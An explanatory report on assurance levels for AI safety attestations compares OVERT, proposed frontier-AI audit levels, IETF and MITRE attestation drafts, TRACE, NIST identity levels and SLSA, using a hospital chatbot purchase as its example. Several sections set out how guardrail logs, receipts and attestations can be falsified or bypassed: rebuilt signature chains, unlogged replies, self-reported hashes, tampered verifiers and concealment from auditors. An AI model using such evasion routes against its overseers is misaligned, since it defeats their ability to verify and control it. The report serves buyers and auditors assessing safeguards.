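# Assurance levels for AI safety attestations, from self-attestation to hardware-rooted remote attestation

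## What an attestation is and what an assurance level grades

An attestation is a statement by an identifiable party or device that a claim about a system is true, offered for others to rely on. Companies that build or run AI systems make safety attestations, for example that a named model answered a request, that a filter ran on the reply, or that an outside team tested the system before release. An attestation can be a letter that a manager signs or a short file that a processor signs with a key its manufacturer built into the chip. An assurance level grades how much confidence the evidence behind a claim deserves.

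The word "attestation" has two main senses, both listed under *attestation* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In product certification, someone decides that a product has met specified requirements and issues a statement to that effect. In computer security, hardware signs measurements of the software on a machine, and whoever asked for them validates the signature and the measurements. The security sense is narrow and doesn't cover whether the software is any good. Under *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security, attestation establishes whether a device is authentic, whether its configuration is known, and whether it runs known software that nobody has altered without permission.

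A hospital's purchase makes the problem concrete. Suppose the hospital buys a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and the vendor makes three claims:

- (a) the model in service is the one that was evaluated;
- (b) guardrail G, a program that screens the chatbot's output and blocks some of it, screens every reply;
- (c) harmful medical advice is rare.

Several kinds of evidence can help the hospital decide how far to trust such claims. Scheme documents set out what each assurance level requires. Audit records and field experiments show how often vendors' statements and auditors' reports were wrong. Prototypes and deployed services show what hardware attestation can do in practice, and published attacks show where it fails. Buyer studies show how buyers interpret the levels when choosing a product.

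### The claim, the evidence and the parties

An attestation involves four things that are easy to confuse. The claim is a statement such as "G screened this reply". The evidence is whatever bears on whether the claim is true. One party vouches for the claim by signing it with its name or key. The relying party acts on the claim, for example by giving patients access to the chatbot, as the hospital does.

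For hardware attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the roles standard names. The document is better known as RFC 9334, its Internet Engineering Task Force number. The attester, typically a device, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which describe acceptable software, and issues an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to the result to decide what to do, such as whether to send health records to the machine. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to using a passport, where the citizen is the attester, the birth certificate is evidence, the passport agency is the verifier, and the immigration desk is the relying party. The officer at the desk accepts the passport without seeing the birth certificate because the officer trusts the agency.

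Another role is the endorser, usually the manufacturer, who vouches for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence. The verifier has to accept the endorser's word for some component, called a root of trust, about which no evidence exists. Hardware attestation therefore still rests on someone's word, but that someone is a chipmaker with no particular stake in selling this chatbot. However, RFC 9334 lets one organisation fill several roles, and if the vendor runs the verifier and forwards only a "pass", the hospital again has to trust the vendor.

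Auditors divide the work in a similar way. Their international standard for assurance outside financial statements, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), has a responsible party (here the vendor), a practitioner who gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, and intended users who read the report. In an "attestation engagement", someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, and the practitioner concludes whether the outcome is free of material misstatement. "Evidence" is broader here than in RFC 9334. It covers any information the practitioner uses, and the practitioner must consider its quantity and quality separately. The broader sense suits the hospital better because much of what it needs to know cannot come from a chip.

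A self-attestation is a claim that a party makes about its own system. *Attestation*, a definition from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, states that a statement of conformity carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. This applies to outside certificates too. If the hospital wants a remedy when claim (b) proves false, it has to write claim (b) into the contract.

### Hashes and signatures

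The technical kinds of evidence depend on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so anyone with a copy of the file can check that it is unchanged by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the original. To make a digital signature, the signer signs a message with a private key that they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

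*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that combines the two and bears directly on claim (b). Protected hardware hashes the program that contains the guardrail, adds a hash of the request and the reply, and signs the result. In tampering tests, changing a line of guardrail code produced the wrong program hash in all 10 trials. Changing a byte in the signed document broke the signature in all 100 trials, and a changed reply failed to match its hash in all 100 trials.

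That test shows that the checks catch alteration, but not whether a signed statement was true in the first place or whether the hashed program is any good. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, argues that a software hash is meaningful to a customer only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit of that software.

### What the vendor could offer

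The vendor has four kinds of evidence to choose from, and each does a different job for each claim.

| Evidence | (a) Same model as evaluated | (b) G screens every reply | (c) Harmful advice is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed letter | Vendor names the model and version | Vendor states that G is always on | Vendor gives a rate from its own tests |
| Auditor's report | Auditor compares deployment records with the evaluated version | Auditor inspects the configuration and tries a sample of requests | Auditor reviews or repeats the tests, including how the vendor counted harm |
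| Signed logs | Each entry names the model version behind one reply | Each entry records G's decision on one reply | Logs that keep the text give clinicians real conversations to score |
| Hardware attestation report | Hash of the loaded software and, if the design includes them, of the model's weights | Hash of the program that passes replies through G | Nothing direct; at most, proof that a given test program produced a given score |

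The letter costs the least and is useful mainly because the hospital can hold a named signer to it. Signed logs are harder to tamper with afterwards. In Glacis' *OVERT 1.1*, a format published by a company that sells attestation tools, the program writes a signed receipt for each event and chains it to the previous receipt, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain. However, an operator who holds the signing key can rebuild the whole chain undetected unless an outsider kept a copy of some part of it. A reply that bypasses the logging program also leaves the chain intact, because it never gets a receipt. The hospital could catch such omissions by counting the replies itself and comparing the total with the number of receipts.

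The rows of the table rank differently for different claims, and hardware is not always at the top. For claim (c), a careful auditor with clinicians on the team provides far more useful evidence than a chip. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts evidence about privacy into six classes and treats them as complementary for this reason. Attestation belongs to the class that supports claims about which code, policy and isolation settings were active. Other claims need other classes, often several together.

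Proving one claim also does not prove the next. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the content-safety guardrail, Llama Guard 3, had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe material, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items. A hospital could have perfect evidence that such a guardrail screened every reply, and its patients could still be reading dangerous advice.

Claim (c) is also the only one of the three that nobody can test as the vendor words it, because "harmful" and "rare" need definitions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real users' conversations in four countries, scores the likelihood and severity of harm on separate seven-point scales. Telling someone to stop prescribed medication at once is at the top of the likelihood scale, and death and permanent disability are at the top of the severity scale. A vendor that counts only advice scoring high on both scales will report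 a much lower rate than one that counts advice scoring high on either.

An AI system can also do harm by leaving out something the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A vendor that searches replies for dangerous sentences would miss most of those. Claim (c) also depends on claim (a), because the eightfold difference between the best and worst models makes a harm rate measured on one model poor evidence about another. If the vendor swaps the model, its evidence for (c) lapses too.

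"Rare" is a matter of arithmetic. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance that n independent test conversations all come out clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that n clean results leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning AI test results into deployment decisions, calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to put the rate of harmful conversations below 10%, 299 to put it below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. A vendor that shows the hospital 300 clean conversations has therefore shown only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 100 harmful conversations a day if the system handles 10,000. Even this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what patients really ask. Srivastava wants the buyer to set the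 tolerable rate before the test. If the upper bound is above that rate, the claim is treated as unresolved rather than safe.

### Assurance levels and risk tiers

NIST defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim, and notes that people typically obtain it relative to a set of specific claims. The phrase "a high-assurance chatbot" is therefore incomplete without the claims the assurance covers. The hospital might have strong grounds for (a), moderate grounds for (b) and almost none for (c), all for the same product.

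A risk tier, unlike an assurance level, indicates how much harm the system could do. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes tiers as categories of expected harm, each with responses fixed in advance. The tier can be assigned before anyone has looked at the evidence. At UChicago Medicine, a hospital system in Chicago, staff sort every AI submission by risk level before evaluation begins (Dyrda, 2026, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*). A chatbot that discusses symptoms would be placed in a high tier and one that reads out the cafeteria menu in a low tier, regardless of the documents their vendors provide.

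Deciding how much assurance a given risk calls for involves both scales. App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels*, part of a security scheme for software applications, keeps them separate. Both of its levels have the same security requirements and differ only in the method of assessment. The company that relies on the scheme (Google is the example given), not the app's developer, chooses the level by considering how sensitive the data is and how many users are exposed. On the same reasoning, the hospital would demand strong evidence about the symptom chatbot but accept a letter about the menu.

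An assurance level grades the evidence, so a bad finding can have a high level. Suppose an auditor with full access to the vendor's systems discovers that G was off for a fifth of all replies in March. That is a high-assurance conclusion, and it refutes claim (b). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. They accept that an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, but they mostly use favourable examples because they expect companies to fix problems before the results come out. In accounting, the model reports for ISSA 5000, the international standard for sustainability assurance, include one with an adverse conclusion, according to the trade publication *The Accountant*.

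Some schemes put the quality of the evidence and the quality of the finding on one scale. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a stage of a system's life cycle gets a 1 if assessors lacked the access to rate some part of it, and a 2 if they had the access and gave some part the lowest mark. Ratings of 3 and 4 go to better compliance. A stage rated 1 may therefore comply better than one rated 2, and a buyer who sees only the number can't tell whether the assessors lacked access or found poor compliance.

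Srivastava separately grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence, from the team that built the system up to an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. Other schemes include independence in the assurance level itself. The four levels in Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* run from controls that the operator only declares to proof that an independent assessor verifies.

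### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors have long used two grades of assurance, and the AI schemes take their vocabulary from auditing. Both grades depend on engagement risk, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text defines as the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. This definition covers only the mistake of passing something that should have failed.

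For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner runs fewer or different tests, or takes smaller samples, and accepts a greater risk. ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the accountants' institute for England and Wales, words the limited conclusion as "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. Both grades use the same threshold for what counts as material, and neither eliminates the risk.

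In a reasonable-assurance report on claim (b), the auditor would give the opinion that G screened every reply during the period. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor would state only that they found no sign that it hadn't. An auditor could make the second statement after examining fairly little evidence, a difference that is easy to miss in a sales brochure.

Limited assurance can involve almost any amount of work the parties agree on, as long as the assurance is meaningful and falls short of reasonable assurance. ICAEW contrasts a review of a listed company's half-year accounts with a review of a carbon footprint that one employee compiled on a spreadsheet. The accounts review can be light because the same auditor has recently tested the company's controls and double-entry bookkeeping provides cross-checks. The carbon footprint has neither safeguard, so the same light review gives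 much less confidence. A chatbot vendor's record of when its guardrail ran is probably more like the spreadsheet. The hospital should read the auditor's description of the work done before it gives any weight to the word "limited".

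## How current AI schemes define their levels

Two of the schemes published in 2026 have a level called AAL-2, but the two levels have little in common. OVERT is a standard for recording what an AI system's controls did while it ran. An operator reaches OVERT AAL-2 once its controls act on live requests, even if nobody outside the company checks. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditing AI companies, AAL-2 is an outside audit that takes months. AAL stands for "Attestation Assurance Level" in OVERT and "AI Assurance Level" in the audit scheme, and NIST already used the same abbreviation for grades of login security. A vendor's claim of "AAL-2" is therefore ambiguous unless the vendor names the scheme.

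### The OVERT levels

Glacis published version 1.0 of the OVERT standard in March 2026 and version 1.1 in June. According to its home page, OVERT's *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), the standard aims to provide independent proof that an operator's declared policies and controls executed, without protected content leaving the operator's environment. The first three columns of the table below follow Glacis' documentation, and the last shows what the requirements leave open. The notary is the service that signs the records.

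| Level | Requirement | Who vouches | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT AAL-1 | The operator declares its controls | Operator | Everything, including whether the controls exist |
| OVERT AAL-2 | Controls act on live requests; signed records are optional | Operator | The operator's account of when the controls ran |
| OVERT AAL-3 | Each governed decision produces a signed receipt, chained to the last | Operator, through a notary it controls | The whole chain, if the operator rebuilds it with its own key |
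| OVERT AAL-4 | The same receipts, with a notary and an assessor independent of the operator | Notary and assessor | Anything the operator's software misreports to an honest notary |

The step from OVERT AAL-1 to AAL-2 changes the system more than it changes the evidence. Glacis' examples of active controls are tools blocked by default, limits on outgoing data and checks for personal information. These may well make the product safer, but because AAL-2 makes signed records optional and requires no outside party, a hospital could still be relying on the vendor's word that guardrail G was on.

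A control can run on every request and still miss a lot, as with Llama Guard 3. *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI* (Braidwood, 2026), by the chief executive of Glacis, describes a test in which 64 of 489 attempts got around a research assistant's written rules. No OVERT level by itself gives such a failure rate, but the standard separately requires safety claims to come with sample sizes and confidence intervals.

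### What a receipt contains

A receipt is a short signed file about one event. Glacis' *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026) gives a sample receipt for a program that drafts clinical notes. The file holds hashes of the input and output, which identify the text without containing it. It also records that the system evaluated 14 rules, that none triggered, and that a check for leaking health information passed. Further hashes identify the running software and the previous receipt, and a number gives the receipt's place in the chain.

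The program first puts the data into a canonical form, with a fixed field order and formatting, so that two programs recording the same facts get the same hash. The operator signs the result and a witness countersigns it. Anyone checking the receipt confirms that the format is valid, that the signatures match the public keys and that the link to the previous receipt is intact.

The receipts go into a log modelled on Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting unauthorised website certificates. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. The operator can then show that a receipt belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes. Outsiders monitor the certificate logs, but at OVERT AAL-3 the operator controls the notary and no outsider has to check the log. Certificate Transparency, which Braidwood presents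 as the precedent for OVERT, is therefore a weaker comparison at that level.

The witness's signature in the sample adds independence only if someone other than the operator holds the witness's key. The sample identifies the witness only by a public key, so a relying party would have to find out whose key it is. The sample also includes a hash of the running software. If the software computes that hash itself, an altered version can report the old value, and an honest witness will countersign it.

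### Hardware or independence at the top of OVERT

Because of this second weakness, it matters what OVERT AAL-4 requires. Glacis has described the level in two ways. Braidwood's launch post calls it "hardware-rooted". The documentation requires an independent notary and an independent assessor, and its requirements table does not list hardware. Glacis' *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence* also defines the level by independence, as third-party, tamper-evident proof.

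The two versions would protect the hospital against different failures. A chip that measures the software makes it much harder to pass off an altered program as the approved one, but the vendor could still keep all the records and hand over only the favorable ones. An outside notary makes it hard to rewrite the records later, but can't verify that the approved program sent them.

Independence is the safer reading, since both documentation pages support it and the launch post has only a two-word label. But this is an inference from Glacis' summaries, which don't specify whether the binding definitions, in Part I of the standard, also require hardware. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor to state in the contract who runs the notary, who did the assessment, and whether any hardware measured the software.

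A second conflict is between OVERT's lowest level, AAL-1, which is self-attestation by definition, and one of its design principles. The principle requires whoever attests to be structurally independent of the party under scrutiny, and it ends with the sentence "Self‑attestation is not compliant." Perhaps Glacis means AAL-1 only as a name for where most companies start, since its documentation presents the tiers as a way to adopt the standard in stages. Taken strictly, though, the principle also excludes OVERT AAL-2 and AAL-3, where no independent party vouches for anything, so only AAL-4 plainly satisfies it.

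OVERT has a second scale. Glacis rates its own runtime product as "Level 1 Core / AAL-3", so "OVERT Level 3" does not mean AAL-3. The Levels concern conformance to the standard. Glacis' *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026) requires each deployment to use one registered protocol profile, and an operator that merely declares its own profile cannot claim Level 3 or Level 4. Operators can also write a target level into a configuration file before they have reached it.

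Glacis has a commercial interest in OVERT. It wrote the first draft of the standard, maintains the reference tools for verification, sells a product that produces receipts, and has filed three provisional US patent applications on the methods. It has also irrevocably promised not to assert its patents against any implementation that conforms to the standard, and under its policy no company has unilateral control over certification. These commitments make it easier for a competitor to build a rival notary, but they don't show that any independent notary or assessor is operating yet, and OVERT AAL-4 requires both.

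### Audit levels for AI companies

The audit scheme's lowest level involves an outsider, as OVERT's highest level does. Brundage and colleagues grade an auditor's whole engagement with a company that develops leading AI models. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Would catch | Would miss | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
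| Audit AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; company statements; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | January 2026, with early pilots already done |
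| Audit AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| Audit AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Possibly early 2027 |
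| Audit AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate audit teams with full access; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

Audit AAL-2 needed investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' trade secrets, and the 2027 dates depended on significant research spending beginning soon. In January 2026 the authors recommended at least audit AAL-1 for all leading AI systems, and wanted the developers of the most advanced ones to reach audit AAL-2 soon.

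The levels differ most in how well they guard against deception by the company. An auditor at the lower two levels can find mistakes but is unlikely to find fraud. At audit AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so self-attestation remains part of the evidence even though it has no level of its own. At audit AAL-2, the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's internal tests. This still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Audit AAL-3 drops most of that assumption, and audit AAL-4 should remain reliable even when a well-funded company takes every chance to cheat.

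Brundage and colleagues are also concerned with what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the whole. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal or customised model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the instructions to the model after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe in combination.
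- The public service is secure but the servers that hold the model's weights are not.

Each of these could affect the hospital. Its chatbot vendor may build on a large developer's model and cite that developer's audit. If the developer supplied a custom version, the audit may not have covered it. Even if the audit did cover it, a favourable result is no evidence about G, which the vendor added afterwards. Audit AAL-2 would help more than AAL-1 with claim (a), that the model in service is the one that was evaluated, because at that level the auditor compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models.

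Higher levels also require more independence from the auditor. Ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures are enough at audit AAL-1. Audit AAL-2 requires waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and auditors must not depend too heavily on one client's fees. From audit AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect government involvement at audit AAL-4, which they intend for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

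Hardware attestation appears only at audit AAL-4, as one method among several. Auditors would also make unannounced visits, interview staff, offer bounties to whistleblowers and try to defeat their own verification tools. They would destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering, which makes sense only if a chip's own report might be false. Brundage and colleagues treat a hardware root as another thing auditors have to check, while OVERT's launch post treats it as the mark of the highest level.

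### A grade for each claim

The schemes for hardware evidence start from the chip's report and grade what a verifier can conclude from it. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out a common format for those conclusions. It dates from May 2026 and expires on 19 November, because such drafts are valid for at most six months.

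AR4SI has no overall level. The verifier instead gives the relying party a "trustworthiness vector" with up to eight entries, each about a different aspect of the machine:

| Entry | What the verifier assesses |
|---|---|
| Instance identity | Whether it recognises this particular machine |
| Configuration | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities |
| Executables | Whether memory holds only approved programs |
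| File system | Whether the directories hold only approved files |
| Hardware | Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine and sound |
| Runtime opacity | Whether outside software can see into memory |
| Storage opacity | Whether stored secrets have adequate encryption |
| Sourced data | Whether data from other systems came from trustworthy machines |

Each entry is a whole number from −128 to 127 and falls into one of four tiers. The values −1, 0 and 1 are in the tier "none", which covers cases where the verifier failed, had too little evidence, or couldn't interpret what it received. For reasons defined in the standard, 2 to 31 is "affirming", 32 to 95 is "warning" and 96 to 127 is "contraindicated", meaning that the verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in that respect. The other negative numbers are for reasons outside the standard. If several values apply, the verifier must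 report one from the worst tier.

The exact number can matter as much as the tier. For executables, a value of 2 means only approved programs were loaded during and after start-up, while 3 covers start-up alone. Both are in the affirming tier, so a hospital whose software reads only the tier would treat them alike, even though with a 3 the vendor could have loaded other programs after start-up. For hardware, a value of 32 means the equipment is genuine but has known security flaws, which a plain "genuine hardware" result would not show.

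Voit and colleagues recommend that the relying party treat a 0 exactly like a missing entry. A vector might contain one affirming entry and no warnings because the verifier assessed nothing else, so the hospital has to list the entries it requires as well as reject bad values. A symptom chatbot that consults an outside drug database would get a warning for sourced data unless the machine supplying the database had itself passed attestation.

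This format preserves differences that a scale from 1 to 4 would lose, but the relying party has to do more work. It also has to trust the verifier, because AR4SI leaves it to verifiers to publish the types of evaluation they perform and does not require them to prove how they reached a particular value. None of the eight entries covers the quality of a model's answers, and G would appear only indirectly, as an approved program, file or setting.

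### How deep the measurement goes

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, wrote another draft with two confidential-computing companies. In it, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, offer three "attestation depth profiles" as guidance to implementers:

- Hardware: the evidence shows that the program runs in a genuine TEE, the isolated part of a computer, with acceptable firmware.
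- Workload: the evidence also identifies the software in the TEE, by comparing it with approved hashes.
- Full: software in the TEE also checks the running system repeatedly, every 60 seconds by default, for changes to the operating system and for unexpected programs or network connections.

This scheme ranks its profiles by how deeply and how continuously they measure the system. The distinction is useful for assessing claim (b), that G screens every reply. The Hardware profile provides no evidence about G. The Workload profile can include a hash of G's filter-rule files, taken when the system loads them, and a hash of the software containing any hard-coded rules. The Full profile might reveal an intruder who later starts a new program to bypass G.

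Spina and colleagues acknowledge that even the Full profile would miss some attacks. An attacker who changes only data in memory, for example by giving a user administrator rights, may go undetected. An attacker could presumably change a setting that turns G off in the same way. The framework also excludes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, and physical attacks on the chip, which the draft leaves to the cloud provider's security.

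The buyer receives a single verdict of pass, alert or fail. A failure in any active layer fails the whole machine, but layers outside the chosen profile don't count. A pass under the Hardware profile is therefore very different from a pass under the Full profile, so the operator must disclose which layers were active. The program that produces the verdict runs inside or beside the TEE, and the raw evidence stays there. Spina and colleagues warn that a tampered version of this program could sign false passes with full authority, and recommend measuring its rules too.

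The framework includes a separate declaration of whom the relying party is willing to trust. The signature on the evidence may lead directly to the chipmaker's published key (Type A), pass through a checking service run by the cloud provider (Type B), or pass through an online service run by the chipmaker (Type C). A "provider-inclusive" relying party accepts all three types, a "provider-limited" one accepts some, and a "provider-independent" one accepts only Type A. Spina and colleagues insist that the types are descriptions, not ranks.

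The draft defaults to the provider-independent stance for end users, because they did not choose the cloud provider. AI systems could have trouble meeting that default. In the draft's example of a confidential AI system, the main processor has Type A evidence, but the graphics chip, where much of a model's computation usually runs, has Type C evidence. A patient who followed the default would have to reject the system. The hospital could accept it under a provider-limited policy, but it would then be trusting the graphics chipmaker to be honest in running an online service as well as in making chips.

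### TRACE and other record formats

TRACE (2026), short for Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a format for signed records about AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks). Version 0.1 defines no assurance levels of its own. Each record contains the model's name and a hash of its weights, the TEE's type and measurement, a hash of the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data, and a hash and count of the agent's tool calls. The format supports Intel and AMD TEEs and NVIDIA's H100 graphics chip.

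TRACE specifies hardware-attested records, a kind of evidence that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their highest level, audit AAL-4. Hardware attestation alone does not qualify a TRACE record for that level, because the record may come from a company that no auditor has visited, and it covers one agent rather than the company's other models, staff or computing use.

TRACE borrows grades from other schemes. One field gives a level from SLSA, an older scheme for how securely a developer built a piece of software. Another gives the verifier's appraisal in the vocabulary of AR4SI. In the published example, this appraisal is the single word "affirming", accompanied by the verifier's address and a reference to its policy. Someone who reads only that word does not see the entries that Voit and colleagues kept separate, and would have to follow the reference to learn what the verifier examined.

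OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing products, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took over its governance in August 2026. The move reduces OPAQUE's control over the text, but it is less clear who is responsible for the technical work. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) names the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host. Infosecurity Magazine removed the same statement from its article after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed it from theirs. The reference library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, which suggests interest but is weak evidence of how many agents produce TRACE records, since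 automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

Microsoft takes another approach with its governance software for AI agents. Its *AGT Conformance* describes automated tests that developers can run themselves, each named after the part of the specification it checks. These tests make a claim of conformance easy to recheck, but a buyer would still need evidence that the deployed software is the version that passed.

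### What each scheme ranks

A level in one of these schemes can't be converted into a level in another. One vendor could have the outside notary and assessor that OVERT AAL-4 requires but none of the runtime checks in MITRE's Full profile, while another could run those checks every minute without an outside assessor. It is more useful for the hospital to ask separately about independence, access, root of trust and continuity than to ask for a high level.

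| Scheme | Independence of whoever vouches | Depth of access | Strength of the root of trust | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Main difference at the top: outside notary and assessor | No grade | Unclear: only the launch post mentions hardware, at AAL-4 | Receipts for each governed decision from AAL-3 |
| Audit AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Outsiders at every level, with stricter rules higher up | Main difference: from queries and statements to everything | Hardware attestation at AAL-4, alongside physical checks | From a few weeks to continuous |
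| AR4SI | No grade; the relying party chooses its verifier | No grade; missing entries show what the verifier did not assess | A separate entry for hardware | One value distinguishes checks at start-up from later ones |
| MITRE depth profiles | No grade | Main difference: hardware, then software, then behaviour | The same hardware evidence in every profile | Repeated checks in the Full profile only |
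| MITRE trust stances | The relying party decides which companies' services it accepts | No grade | Three types of path to the chipmaker's key, without a ranking | No grade |
| TRACE 0.1 | No grade; the record names the verifier | No grade | Hardware attestation as the starting point | No grade; each record has a time stamp |

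## What older level schemes learned

The AI schemes are too new to have much track record, but computer security has had schemes with assurance levels for decades. Their designers had to choose between a single ladder, on which each product gets one number, and several scales that grade different properties separately. NIST's identity guidelines, the supply-chain framework SLSA and the US scheme for evaluating security products all started with a single ladder and later dropped it. The US standard for encryption modules, the EU's Cybersecurity Act and Singapore's label for smart devices each use a single ladder.

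### Three scales for digital identity

Logging in to a government website can involve three checks. In identity proofing, the agency establishes who someone is when they open an account. In authentication, it checks at each login that the same person has come back. In federation, another organisation handles the login and vouches for the user in a signed message to the agency. US federal agencies used to grade all three with a single Level of Assurance, from 1 to 4.

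*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017), the third revision of NIST's rules, dropped the single number. Agencies now choose a level from 1 to 3 for each function, and the guidelines warn them not to assume that the three levels will match. Suppose the hospital's patients want to return to private conversations with the chatbot without giving their legal names. They need a strong login but no identity proofing. The old scheme tied the two together, so the hospital would have had to collect and protect identity documents it didn't need.

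NIST (2022) adds in its FAQ that the old levels were badly spaced. Levels 2 and 3 had nearly the same identity proofing. Logins at levels 1 and 2 differed mainly in minimum password length, which rose from six characters to eight. Level 2, done properly, meant checking someone's identity and then protecting the account with only a password. An executive order forbade that when personal information was involved, but many federal systems were operating at level 2.

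NIST could have fixed the spacing by moving the levels. Level 2 had a more basic problem because it combined a moderate check of one kind with a weak check of another under a single number, which hid the mismatch.

Revision 4, which NIST (2025) published after nearly 6,000 public comments, keeps the three scales. The table follows NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*.

| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (NIST AAL) | Federation (FAL) |
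|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits large-scale attacks and invented identities | Minimal protection, mainly against password attacks | Protects against forged messages |
| 2 | Also limits targeted attacks and basic forgery of documents | Several factors, with a phishing-resistant option | Also protects against messages an attacker injects |
| 3 | Also limits sophisticated attacks and advanced forgery | Phishing resistance compulsory | Also protects against a compromised login provider |

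Agencies again start from a single rating. For each group of users, the agency combines its estimates of possible harm into one impact level (low, moderate or high) and uses it to choose an initial level on each of the three scales. It then adjusts the three levels separately. A low-impact service might stay at level 1 for proofing and federation but need level 2 for authentication because users can see personal information.

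The revision also changed the meaning of IAL1. In 2017, IAL1 required no link between an account and a real person. In 2025, NIST's *Introduction* describes IAL1 as repurposed, and a service that does no identity proofing now has no IAL. A supplier that claims "IAL1" therefore has to say which revision it means, and a contract that cites an AI assurance level needs to name the version of the standard for the same reason.

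### Tracks for software supply chains

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines for protecting software from tampering on its way from source code to user. It centers on provenance, a record of who built a package, how, and from what inputs.

SLSA's *Requirements*, written for the framework's early set of levels, lists 20 requirements under four headings: source, build, provenance and common requirements. Level 4 required all of them. A project with an isolated, well-defended build service could still miss level 3 because it kept its source history for a year instead of the required 18 months.

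Version 1.0 of SLSA, released in 2023, divided the requirements into tracks, each with its own levels. Before that, according to SLSA, a project got no recognition for progress in one area until it had improved in every area. Tracks also let contributors work on different subjects at the same time. According to SLSA's *Security levels*, new tracks can be added without invalidating levels that projects already hold.

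The split left SLSA version 1.0 with only a Build track, because the maintainers expected the source requirements and the old level 4 to change too much to be worth finalizing then. A package could therefore reach the top Build level without meeting any SLSA requirements for protecting its source code. A buyer who saw "level 3" without the word "Build" could easily have missed this. The current version, 1.2, restores source requirements in a separate Source track.

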